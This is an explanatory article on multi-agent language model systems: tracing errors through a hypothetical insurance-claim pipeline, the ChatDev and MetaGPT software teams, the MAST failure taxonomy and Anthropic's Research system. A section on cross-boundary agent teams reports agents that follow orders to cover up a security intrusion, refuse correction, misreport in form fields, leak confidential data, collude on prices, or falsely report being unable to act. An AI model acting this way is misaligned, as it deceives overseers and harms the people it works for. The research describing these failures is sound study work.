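# Multi-agent language model systems in high-stakes work: coordination, tracing and accountability for errors

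## What a multi-agent workflow is and what it means to trace one

In a multi-agent workflow, several language model agents each do part of one piece of work. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It starts from instructions, takes a step such as searching a database or writing a file, and uses the result to choose the next step, continuing until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Its tools are the outside programs it can call, and its memory is the text it carries from one step to the next.

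Definitions of "workflow" vary. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang) uses "agent" only for a system whose model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for one whose path is fixed by code written in advance. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "workflow" more broadly, for several agents that make a sequence of decisions using available tools. The broader sense suits professional practice. Most systems there mix fixed rules with some freedom for the model, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from IMDA, a Singapore government agency.

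The insurer Allianz began using such a system in Australia in July 2025. Its Project Nemo handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes a planner agent that starts the work and other agents that check the customer's cover, look up the weather, search for signs of fraud and work out the payout. Another agent monitors data security. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions for a human employee, who decides on the payment. The agents finish their work less than five minutes after the customer files the claim. Including the human review, a claim takes a few hours or a day instead of several days.

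Suppose a storm breaks a homeowner's skylight, rain ruins the floor beneath it, and the insurer uses four agents to handle the claim. An intake agent reads the claim form and the policy schedule (the page that lists the dates and limits of the cover) and writes a summary. A policy agent compares the summary with the insurance terms and decides whether they cover the damage. A calculation agent works out the payment from the repair estimate, the deductible and the limit. A reviewing agent checks the file and drafts the letter to the homeowner. A handoff occurs wherever one agent's output becomes another's input. The trace is the stored record of the whole run, and it lists which agents acted, in what order, and each agent's input, output and tool calls.

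### Three things a role can be

An agent's role is its part of the work. Naming the role leaves much unspecified, because a designer can create a "reviewing agent" in three largely unrelated ways.

The simplest way to give an agent a role is to put a job title in its prompt, the text that instructs the model, such as "You are an experienced claims reviewer." Nothing else has to change. In CAMEL, a research system that Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a single model plays both the user and the assistant, and the two differ mainly in their instructions. Agents that run on the same model also share its blind spots, so a reviewer of this kind may well misread whatever the agent it is checking misread.

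A role can also restrict an agent's tools and permissions. The calculation agent can read the repair estimate but cannot send money. IMDA advises organisations to prefer such limits to written instructions, since an access control keeps an agent out of a database even if the agent doesn't follow a prompt telling it to leave the database alone.

A role can also mean a separate memory, in which case the reviewing agent starts with an empty context and sees only what someone chose to give it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for helper agents in its coding product, combines all three meanings. Each helper has its own prompt, its own tools and permissions, and its own context window (the text the model can take in at once). The manual recommends a helper when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results and files, which the helper reads and summarizes.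 This saves space, but the main agent never receives the evidence behind the summary.

The difference between these meanings matters when someone is looking for an error. A reviewing agent without access to the policy schedule cannot check a date against it, whatever the agent's title. One that shares the intake agent's whole memory can check the date, but it starts with the wrong date already recorded as settled.

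### Pipeline, orchestrator and peers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system by its set of agents, the environment they share, who may message whom, and the policy that coordinates them. A system with one agent is a single-agent system, and a system with more than one is a multi-agent system. The same four claims agents can therefore form quite different systems, depending on who may message whom and which policy coordinates them.

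In a pipeline, the agents work in a fixed order, intake to policy to calculation to review, and each receives the previous agent's output. Ordinary code can check the output at the handoffs and stop the run if, say, the payment exceeds the policy limit. Qi and colleagues regard this as the easiest arrangement to debug because every agent has a definite input and output, but an early mistake can carry through every later step.

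An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides the work, assigns it to other agents and combines their results. In the claim, it could have the policy agent examine the cover, the calculation agent price the repair and the intake agent look for missing documents at the same time. It could also give the same question to three copies of the policy agent and take the majority answer, which Anthropic calls voting. The designer has to decide whether the orchestrator may override another agent, whether it keeps information from earlier rounds and what makes it stop. Much depends on these decisions, which an outsider would not see. A central orchestrator keeps the plan consistent, but if it fails, the whole run fails.

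In a dialogue among peers, no agent directs the others. The calculation agent can ask the policy agent which limit applies, the reviewing agent can object to the answer, and the exchange continues until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. The messages are harder to follow than in a pipeline because there are more routes they can take. A pipeline of four agents has three handoffs, but if each of the four can write to each of the others, there are 4 × 3 = 12 one-way channels. With ten agents there are 90.

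IMDA suggests running agents in sequence for well-defined work with known steps, and having them collaborate more loosely on open-ended work that needs several lines of inquiry. Most claims handling looks like well-defined work, though a disputed fire or a suspected fraud may not be.

### One wrong date

Suppose the homeowner's policy schedule gives the start of cover as 03/04/2026. This insurer writes the month first, so cover began on 4 March, before the storm on 20 March. The intake agent reads the day first and writes in its summary that cover began on 3 April.

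The policy agent then compares the two dates, finds that the damage came before the cover, and cites the right clause. The calculation agent sets the payment at zero. The reviewing agent receives the summary, the finding and the calculation, finds that they agree, and drafts a refusal. Three of the four agents did their work correctly on the input they had. The refusal first appears in the policy agent's output, so a person who looks for the fault there will find sound reasoning from a false premise. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes the central problem with agent pipelines as a failure that is visible at the end without its origin being visible.

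In other arrangements, the error spreads differently but has much the same result. An orchestrator might copy the misread date into its instructions to three workers. Their matching answers could look like independent confirmation, though all three rely on the same misreading. Among peers, the reviewing agent might ask the intake agent to confirm the date, and the intake agent might answer from its own summary, repeating the error.

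Ordinary language makes the error harder to see. The date on the schedule was ambiguous, and a careful reader would have paused over it, but "Cover began on 3 April" is unambiguous. Structured messages help somewhat, since a program can reject a date with a thirteenth month, but it would accept 3 April, which is a valid date.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same claim can produce different outputs each time it is processed. An engineer who runs the homeowner's claim again may see the intake agent read the date correctly and the system approve the payment. This shows that the system can handle the claim correctly, but doesn't explain the original refusal. IMDA adds that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as such agents interact, so tests of each agent alone cannot predict what the group will do.

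Builders worry about long chains of agents because errors can accumulate. If each of four agents handled 95 claims in 100 correctly, their mistakes were independent, and no agent ever corrected another, about 81 claims in 100 (0.95⁴) would come out right. In real systems, though, later agents sometimes catch earlier errors, and agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors.

People can disagree about which agent was at fault even when they know every fact. The intake agent misread the date, but *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of how to find the agent responsible for a failed run, assigns the decisive failure to a checking agent if that agent had an explicit duty to catch such an error and could still have done so. Under that rule, the reviewing agent is at fault if its instructions told it to compare dates with the original schedule, and otherwise the intake agent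 is. A reader can't tell which of them was at fault from a record that omits those instructions.

### Tracing an error and answering for it

The refused claim raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether anyone can trace the refusal back to the misread date, which agent and step caused the refusal, and who has to put it right.

Traceability, in the international software engineering standard cited by Azarang (2026) in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, is the degree to which relationships can be established between items, especially where one item precedes another. For the claim, that means links from the letter to the policy agent's finding, from the finding to the intake summary, and from the summary to the schedule. Keeping many records does not guarantee these links. Azarang reports a software release process that approved a new version based on fourteen evidence records,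 all of which had an empty field where the tested system should have been identified. Similarly, if the claim's log has no field for human approval, it cannot show whether a person approved the refusal, however many entries it contains. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this point in *Auditable Agents*.

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sharply from reading the trace. A log can show that the intake agent sent its summary, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. Somebody has to infer that or test it, for instance by correcting the date and rerunning the later agents. Agents' explanations of their own decisions also call for caution. Allianz said in January 2026 that it was developing systems with Anthropic to log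 every decision, rationale and data source. In such a log, the data sources are more reliable than the rationales, which Wang and colleagues class as self-reports. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on one it never mentions.

Accountability for an error means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain it, correct it and bear its consequences. A flawless trace may end at "intake agent, step 1", but that agent cannot reopen the claim or compensate the homeowner. The parties behind the agent may include the insurer, a software vendor, the model's developer and a claims department that assumed the technical staff were monitoring it. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable, and it urges them to divide the duties in advance. In one of its cases, a report-drafting system at the accounting firm PwC in Singapore,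 a named owner is accountable for the system's use, a risk team advises on controls, the builders maintain and monitor the system, and subject specialists approve each text.

Someone can also be answerable for decisions that nobody can trace. Suppose a claims manager signs every refusal and nobody keeps a log. When the homeowner complains, the manager is answerable and may have to pay. Nian and colleagues would dispute this description, since they maintain that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", by which they mean enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct what happened. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because they define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with its rules and to assign responsibility for violations, which requires evidence. But their point also applies to the manager, who without a record can apologise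 and pay but cannot explain the refusal or tell whether next week's claims will go the same way.

### What makes work high-stakes

The obvious way to judge how much a mistake matters is by how serious the harm could be. Wrongly refusing a claim for spoiled food costs a household a few hundred dollars. Refusing one for a damaged roof can leave a family with a repair it can't afford, and a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient.

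Whether anyone can undo the action is a separate consideration. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles the lowest tier without an engineer. This tier makes up about 60% of requests and includes password resets. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Insurance decisions are hard to place on such a scale because the insurer can reverse a refusal on appeal, but by then the skylight may have been leaking for two months.

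Allianz treats refusals with more caution than payments. *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company's March 2026 account of its AI policy, reports that potential rejections in the Australian system go to experienced claims handlers. In Allianz's German pet insurance business, by contrast, software processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

Many professions also carry a duty to give reasons. Doctors have to justify treatments, lawyers have to stand behind their citations, and in some fields statutes and courts enforce the duty. Insurers face a version of it. *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, a 2026 trade press report from PYMNTS, predicts that regulators will expect clarity about how an AI system came to route a claim or recommend a payment. The homeowner's letter gives a clearly worded reason, that the damage came before the cover began, and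 cites the correct clause, but the reason is false. The homeowner may notice at once, but a claims handler who has to defend the letter will need to compare the policy schedule with the intake summary to see where it went wrong.

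## ChatDev and MetaGPT: software teams made of agents, and how their runs fail

In the summer of 2023, two research groups published ChatDev and MetaGPT, systems in which language model agents act as a small software company. A user types a request such as "develop a Gomoku game", and agents with titles like chief executive, architect and programmer work on it in turn to produce a folder of code. ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, while MetaGPT's write documents for one another. Both systems are old by the standards of the field, but they still matter because Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied their runs, along with those of five other systems, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to find out what goes wrong inside such teams.

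### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits a software project into design, coding and testing. Coding is divided into writing the code and completing it, and testing into a reviewer reading the code and then a tester running it. A pair of agents handles each of these five subtasks, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. For instance, a reviewer might point out an endless loop, and the programmer replies with revised code. The pair continues until two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or for ten rounds at most. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 played every part.

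Only the result of each phase moves on to the next, to save space. The programmer receives the agreed design without the discussion that led to it. If an agent raised a sound objection during the design phase and then dropped it, the programmer will not see the objection, although a person reading the log might.

Agents in long conversations tend to swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies. ChatDev deals with this by "inception prompting", a technique from the earlier system CAMEL. Both agents start from nearly symmetrical instructions that fix the subtask, the roles, the available tools, the form of the messages and the condition for stopping. Qian and colleagues added a rule for vague instructions, which they call communicative dehallucination. The assistant agent asks for the missing detail, such as the exact name of a library the code depends on, before it revises the code.

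CAMEL, in which one model plays both user and assistant, has no fixed project to work through. The survey *LLMs Working in Harmony* (2025) presents it as a way to generate conversations and study how agents cooperate. *AutoGen* (2023) introduced a toolkit, now called AG2, with which a programmer defines the agents, chooses the pattern of conversation, connects tools and sets the rule for stopping. Huang, Ye and colleagues, who reimplemented more than twenty multi-agent methods for *MASLab* (2025), class CAMEL and AutoGen as mainly two-agent role play. ChatDev and MetaGPT instead send the work through a fixed series of specialised roles.

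### MetaGPT: documents in a common pool

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) distrust conversation as a way for agents to work together. They compare it to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players pass it on, and they complain about agents exchanging pleasantries about lunch. Their agents instead follow standard operating procedures, the written routines that specify what a company's staff should produce and in what form.

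A product manager agent turns the user's request into a requirements document that includes goals, requirements and short statements of what a user would want to do. An architect agent uses this document to list the files, define the data structures and the interfaces between parts, and diagram the order in which the parts call one another. A project manager agent divides the files into tasks, an engineer agent writes the code, and a quality assurance agent writes tests for it.

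The agents put these documents in a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work only when all of them have arrived. The architect reads the requirements and can ignore the test reports. An engineer can look up the original requirements instead of relying on the architect's version. In the insurance claim with the misread date, a pool like this would have let the reviewing agent open the policy schedule if someone had subscribed it to that document.

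In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent write and run unit tests, which are small programs that each check one part of the code. If a test fails, the agent compares the error with the requirements and the design, changes the code and tries again, up to three times.

Hong and colleagues report that users have trouble interrupting an agent or restarting a run from a chosen point, a limitation that matters when investigating a failure. They also state that the human engineers who use MetaGPT are responsible for the outcome.

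### What the 2023 tests measured

Each group tested its own system against the other's and reported that its own did better. Qian and colleagues assembled 1,200 short software requests and ran every system on GPT-3.5. Of ChatDev's programs, 88% compiled and ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's and 36% of those from GPT-Engineer, a single-agent tool. Only 56% of ChatDev's programs were free of placeholders, where the model had left code unwritten. ChatDev took about 148 seconds per program, compared with 16 for GPT-Engineer, and used three times as much text as GPT-Engineer did.

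Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on seven tasks of their own, mostly simple games, and graded the programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. A person had to correct MetaGPT's code 0.83 times per program on average, and ChatDev's 2.5 times.

The tasks, the measures and probably the underlying models differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't show which design was better. The scoring method alone can change a ranking drastically. When Huang and colleagues scored a method called AgentVerse on a set of mathematics problems, it got 79.0% with a language model judging the answers and 25.6% under a strict text-matching rule.

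The comparison with a single model is even less reliable. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compare this with the 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 alone. But in their appendix, GPT-4 alone averages between 72% and 81%, depending on how they worded the request and extracted the code from the reply. They also attribute 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score to running the tests, so without that step it would have scored about 81.7%, roughly the same as the best result for GPT-4 alone. On exercises this small, nearly all of the gain seems to come from running the code, and very little from the roles and documents. The result could differ for larger programs, which need more planning, but a fair comparison would require giving the team and the single agent equal budgets.

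### Whether a job title helps

Hong and colleagues also tested the roles directly, by starting with an engineer agent alone and adding colleagues.

| Team | Working code (1 to 4) | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
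| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The improvement is less impressive because it rests on only two tasks. A more serious problem is that every added role also brings a new document and another round of work, so the test can't separate the effect of the role from that of the extra work. An engineer agent that first wrote its own requirements and design might have done as well, but the test didn't include one.

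Qian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the role by deleting the role descriptions from the agents' prompts while keeping ChatDev's conversations as they were. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, a larger drop than any other deletion caused. But the descriptions also included instructions about the work, which would probably help under any title. The programmer was told to prefer graphical interfaces, and without that instruction it wrote programs that worked only from the command line. The reviewer was told to look carefully for bugs.

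A later experiment by Cemri and colleagues had a similar result. They tested a pair of AG2 agents on 200 school-level mathematics problems and tried two ways to improve accuracy. In one, they gave the pair a better organised prompt with a section on checking the answer. In the other, they replaced the pair with three specialists: a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. With GPT-4, the pair solved 84.75% of the problems with its original prompt and 89.75% with the new one. The specialists solved 85.5%, which is no clear improvement on the original pair. With GPT-4o, the specialists solved 88.8%, about the same as the pair with the new prompt (89.0%).

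In these experiments, the gains appeared where a role came with a task, such as writing a document or running a test. The results give little reason to expect that just telling a model "You are an experienced claims reviewer" will help much, though none of the experiments tested a role title alone, and all of them used models from 2023 and 2024.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Most of the tests above measure how often runs succeed, but Cemri and colleagues studied what happens when they fail. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs did not achieve their goal, depending on the system and its tasks.

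Six experts read 150 runs from five systems, each run averaging more than 15,000 lines of text, and wrote down what went wrong without starting from a list of expected errors. They compared and merged their notes until further reading turned up no new kinds of failure. This approach, known as grounded theory, comes from the social sciences, and it took each expert over 20 hours. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories.

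To see whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way, three annotators labelled five runs independently, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the exercise twice with new runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The annotators reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but it comes from a small number of runs and from people who had just spent about ten hours settling their differences. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy.

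Labelling all 1,642 runs from seven systems by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1, a language model, labelled them. It received each run with definitions of the failure modes and some human-labelled examples. On runs set aside for testing, its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% here since most failure modes are absent from most runs. The model missed roughly 23% of the failures that humans had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were ones humans had not marked.

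| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of history | An agent falls back to an earlier point in the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Missing the end | Agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
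| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts to something else | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on what another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another sent | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
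| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run stops before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | Errors pass because no agent looks for them | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | A check takes place and gets it wrong | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all failure labels, not of runs, since a single run can have several failures. One failure came from a problem in which a woman buys 20 fish at an unstated price. The agents entered the number of fish as a cost of $20 and reported a total of $43. In another problem, a painter has finished 5 of 12 rooms at 7 hours each, so 49 hours of work remain. One agent answered 14. It then reviewed another agent's correct solution and reported a nonexistent error, even though it arrived at 49 itself. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and kept its answer of 14.

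The verification failures should worry a professional user most. ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled and passed review but was unusable, because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents checked only whether code compiled or contained unfinished comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks.

### The username and the product officer

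AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday services such as e-mail, music and a phone. Cemri and colleagues built a team for it in which a supervisor agent holds the user's login details and each service has an agent with that service's documentation. In one run, the supervisor needed to log in to the phone service. The phone agent's documentation specified the username format, but the agent did not pass this on and the supervisor did not ask for it. The login failed repeatedly, and the team failed the task.

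MAST classifies this as information withholding, the rarest of its 14 modes, though "failure to ask" would describe the supervisor just as well. A person reading the log would have to rule out other explanations, because a missing fact looks much the same whether an agent never sent it, the recipient ignored it or the system cut it from the recipient's memory. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats can prevent such failures. They think agents are poor at working out what other agents need to know, and that models may need training for it. That seems too pessimistic for this run, where a login form that specified the required format would probably have prevented the failure. However, a designer has to foresee each such rule.

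Their other main example comes from ChatDev, where a chief product officer agent was supposed to settle the design with the chief executive agent. In some runs the product officer ended the conversation on its own, before the two had dealt with all the task's constraints. Cemri and colleagues classify this in MAST as disobeying the role. They rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

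That is an increase of 9.4 percentage points on a set of 32 programming tasks, or 11 successes instead of 8. The paper's introduction attributes the increase to a workflow change that gave the chief executive the final say. But the rewritten prompts for several roles, shown in the appendix, also told the tester to check edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones. This stricter testing may have contributed more to the increase than the chief executive's final say.

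In a separate experiment, Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow. The code went through review repeatedly, rather than once, until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every comment, up to a fixed number of rounds. Success rose to 40.6% (13 of 32 tasks). Some of the gain may reflect extra attempts, since the original ChatDev did not get the same number of additional rounds. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the exercises, the new prompts raised the score to 90.3% and the new workflow to 91.5%.

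### Design or model?

Cemri and colleagues argue from these results that better models alone will not fix agent teams. They compare the teams to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically if they are badly structured, even when everyone in them is capable. The experiments show that a different design can get better results from the same model, but not how many failures come from design.

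The figure of 44.2% for "system design issues" may overstate the role of design, because the category includes agents that disobey the task, and a weak model will do that in any design. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge this for some of the failure modes. In one of their examples, they asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle with a new word each day, and the program used a fixed list. When they asked again and ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev still used one. They attribute this to ChatDev's design, but GPT-4o may have failed to follow the instruction.

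Better evidence comes from 400 further runs in which they combined both software teams with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and the much weaker CodeLlama 7B. Adding up their counts gives the average number of different failure modes per run:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| MetaGPT | 2.1 | 5.8 |

Both teams had about 2.7 times as many failures with the weaker model. With either model, MetaGPT had a little over a quarter fewer failures than ChatDev. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of team, at least for two models this far apart in ability.

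ChatDev's agents failed to recognise the end of the task in 97 of 100 runs with the weaker model and in 94 with the stronger one. In MetaGPT, the same failure fell from 76 runs to 3. The better model barely helped ChatDev, and MetaGPT's design helped only once the model was good enough to use it. With the stronger model, however, MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev. Part of ChatDev's record may be an artefact, because its rule that a pair keeps working until two revisions change nothing builds in some repetition. Even so, these results are the study's best support for the claim that some failures come from a system's design and will persist when the model improves.

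Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in both successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. For MetaGPT, the label "disobeying the task" appeared in 33.3% of the successful runs and 16.7% of the failed ones. These percentages are probably based on small counts, but they show that a label can mark something that looks wrong without being the reason a run failed. Identifying the agent and step that caused a failure is a separate problem.

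The models are also dated, so some of the recorded failures may now be rare. Of the 1,642 runs, 919 used models from the GPT-4 family, 323 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other 400 used the two open models. Huang and colleagues document one failure that depends heavily on model size. With a 14-billion-parameter model, more than half of AgentVerse's errors on one general knowledge test were formatting errors, in which an agent broke the required layout and the system produced no answer. Larger models from the same family did not have this problem to the same degree. A designer could also have prevented these errors with a more forgiving format.

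### Agents that work for different people

In each of the MAST systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, all the agents serve the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve different users, as when a homeowner's agent writes to an insurer's. Each agent has its own files, tools, passwords and instructions, and can learn about the other side only through messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations, with 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It lists 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using the other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct.

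Many agents never contacted the agent that had what they needed. In one legal scenario, the lead agent had to report on whether a property complied with local zoning rules. It wrote that nobody had supplied the text of the rules, but it had not asked the only other agent in the scenario, which held that text. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1 because the grading was based on the finished document. Even when a directory of the other agents was available, whether a lead agent made contact depended mostly on whether the task description mentioned what the others held.

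Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one case, an agent whose browsing tool was blocked wrongly reported that it could not reach the web, although it could have used the command line. As a result, the team gave up on a question it had the means to answer. Checks did happen where the procedure required them. In a scenario about releasing a trained model, an automatic comparison of numerical outputs rejected a faulty file, and the agents corrected it in later rounds.

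Agents did not always act on the errors they detected. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent had evidence that the intruder had come through one server. The lead agent, which had private orders to cover this up, isolated a different server. When the analyst learned this, it objected and asked the lead to isolate the right one, but the lead refused. In its final report, the analyst named the right server in the text but entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine. Anyone comparing only the form fields of the two agents' reports would conclude that they agreed.

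Conduct is harder to judge across such boundaries, because the same act can be right for one agent and wrong for another. A negotiator should keep its client's lowest price secret, but a compliance agent shouldn't keep evidence secret. In one dispute over a service contract, a vendor's agent revealed its employer's confidential account of an outage, but the settlement still passed all ten checks on its outcome. Buyers' agents colluded on prices only when their instructions encouraged it, and even then some refused and called it bid rigging.

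Shekkizhar and colleagues count seven of their 20 failure modes as having no counterpart in MAST and five as essentially the same in both. The shared ones include accepting claims without checking them and submitting work before a colleague has replied, so newer models have not eliminated these failures. Software did most of the labelling, and Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claims about how often the failures occur. They also ran the models mostly in software from the models' own makers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the program around it.

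Errors are also harder to trace when the agents work for different employers. One of the 20 failure modes, lineage discontinuity, covers a recorded action that nobody can link to the instruction that authorised it. Another is the false statement that a document was not provided, which an outsider cannot distinguish from a lie. The researchers could tell the difference because they had every agent's logs. In a real dispute between a homeowner and an insurer, each side would have only its own logs.

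## Anthropic's Research system: parallel agents under one lead agent

The agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT all work on the same program, so a bad choice by one limits the others. Searching for information is easier to divide, because two agents can read different web pages without interfering with each other. The Research feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude relies on this. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent, or orchestrator, that sends out several subagents to search at the same time.

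### One query, from plan to citations

One of Anthropic's test queries was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Answering it takes many lookups, but they are independent, since an agent can find Apple's directors without knowing Microsoft's.

The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to external memory. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. If the text exceeds that limit, the system cuts some of it off, and the plan could be lost without a saved copy.

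The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent, with an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. In the search for board members, a brief might list ten companies and ask for each director's name and a source. One of Anthropic's prompts, quoted in programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025), instructs the lead agent to start with about three subagents unless the query is straightforward, and to leave extensive searching to them.

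Each subagent has its own context window. It searches, judges the results and writes its next search to fill any gaps, then sends the lead agent a summary of what it found. The lead agent waits for the whole batch to finish. In the meantime, it cannot redirect a subagent, the subagents cannot coordinate with one another, and one slow search can hold up the rest. The lead agent then combines the results and decides whether to send out more subagents.

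Once the system has enough information, it passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the report and the documents, works out where citations belong and attaches them. The user then receives the finished report.

### Better coordination or more tokens?

On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The multi-agent system answered the board-member query correctly, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches. The advantage did not come from a stronger model, because Sonnet 4 is the smaller of the two.

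The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the number of questions. If it is a relative improvement, the team would have scored 38 out of 100 if the single agent scored 20, for example, and the single agent must have scored below 53 because the team cannot score more than 100. Anthropic adds that the system does especially well on queries with several independent directions to pursue, so the figure is a poor guide to work in which each step depends on the one before.

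The team also uses more tokens than a single agent. In Anthropic's usage data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. That is nearly four times as many as a single agent, although users may well give single agents and multi-agent systems different tasks.

Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. The share of variance explained is

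1 − (squared error when predicting scores from token use) / (squared error when predicting the average score every time)

Predicting the scores from the number of tokens used for each result alone would give a fifth of the squared error of always guessing the average. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens", and sees this as support for its design.

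The 80% figure does not show how much coordination contributes. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the analysis covered single agents, teams or both. If it covered only single agents, it shows only that using more tokens helps a single agent. If it covered both, the teams probably used more tokens than the single agents, and any benefit from dividing the work well would look like a benefit of the extra tokens. BrowseComp is also a different test from the one behind the 90.2% gain, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that tokens account for four fifths of that gain.

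A single agent can't simply use as many tokens as a team, because its context window fills up. Four subagents with 200,000-token context windows can hold 800,000 tokens between them, but so could four agents that never coordinated. To isolate the value of coordination, Anthropic would have had to compare its team with several independent agents, or with one agent that regularly condensed its notes, using the same total number of tokens. It reports no such comparison, though other researchers have since compared architectures on equal token budgets.

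Running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries compared with earlier versions of Anthropic's system, which searched one step at a time. However, *Building multi-agent systems*, a later Anthropic guide, warns that teams of agents often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computation. It recommends using teams for thoroughness rather than speed.

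### Vague briefs and hidden causes

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query and wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others ran duplicate searches on 2025 supply chains. All three interpreted the brief reasonably. The mistake was in the brief itself, so an engineer who examined only the subagents' searches would have found nothing obviously wrong.

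Anthropic responded with more detailed briefs and with rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question gets 1 agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than 10 subagents.

Small changes to the lead agent's prompt could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, and a single failed step could send an agent in an entirely different direction. Because two runs may take different routes to a correct answer, Anthropic mainly grades the outcome, along with whether the process was reasonable. The variety of valid routes also makes errors harder to find in a trace, since an unusual step may be harmless.

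Human testers found that the agents kept choosing content farms (websites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The automatic tests had missed this. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

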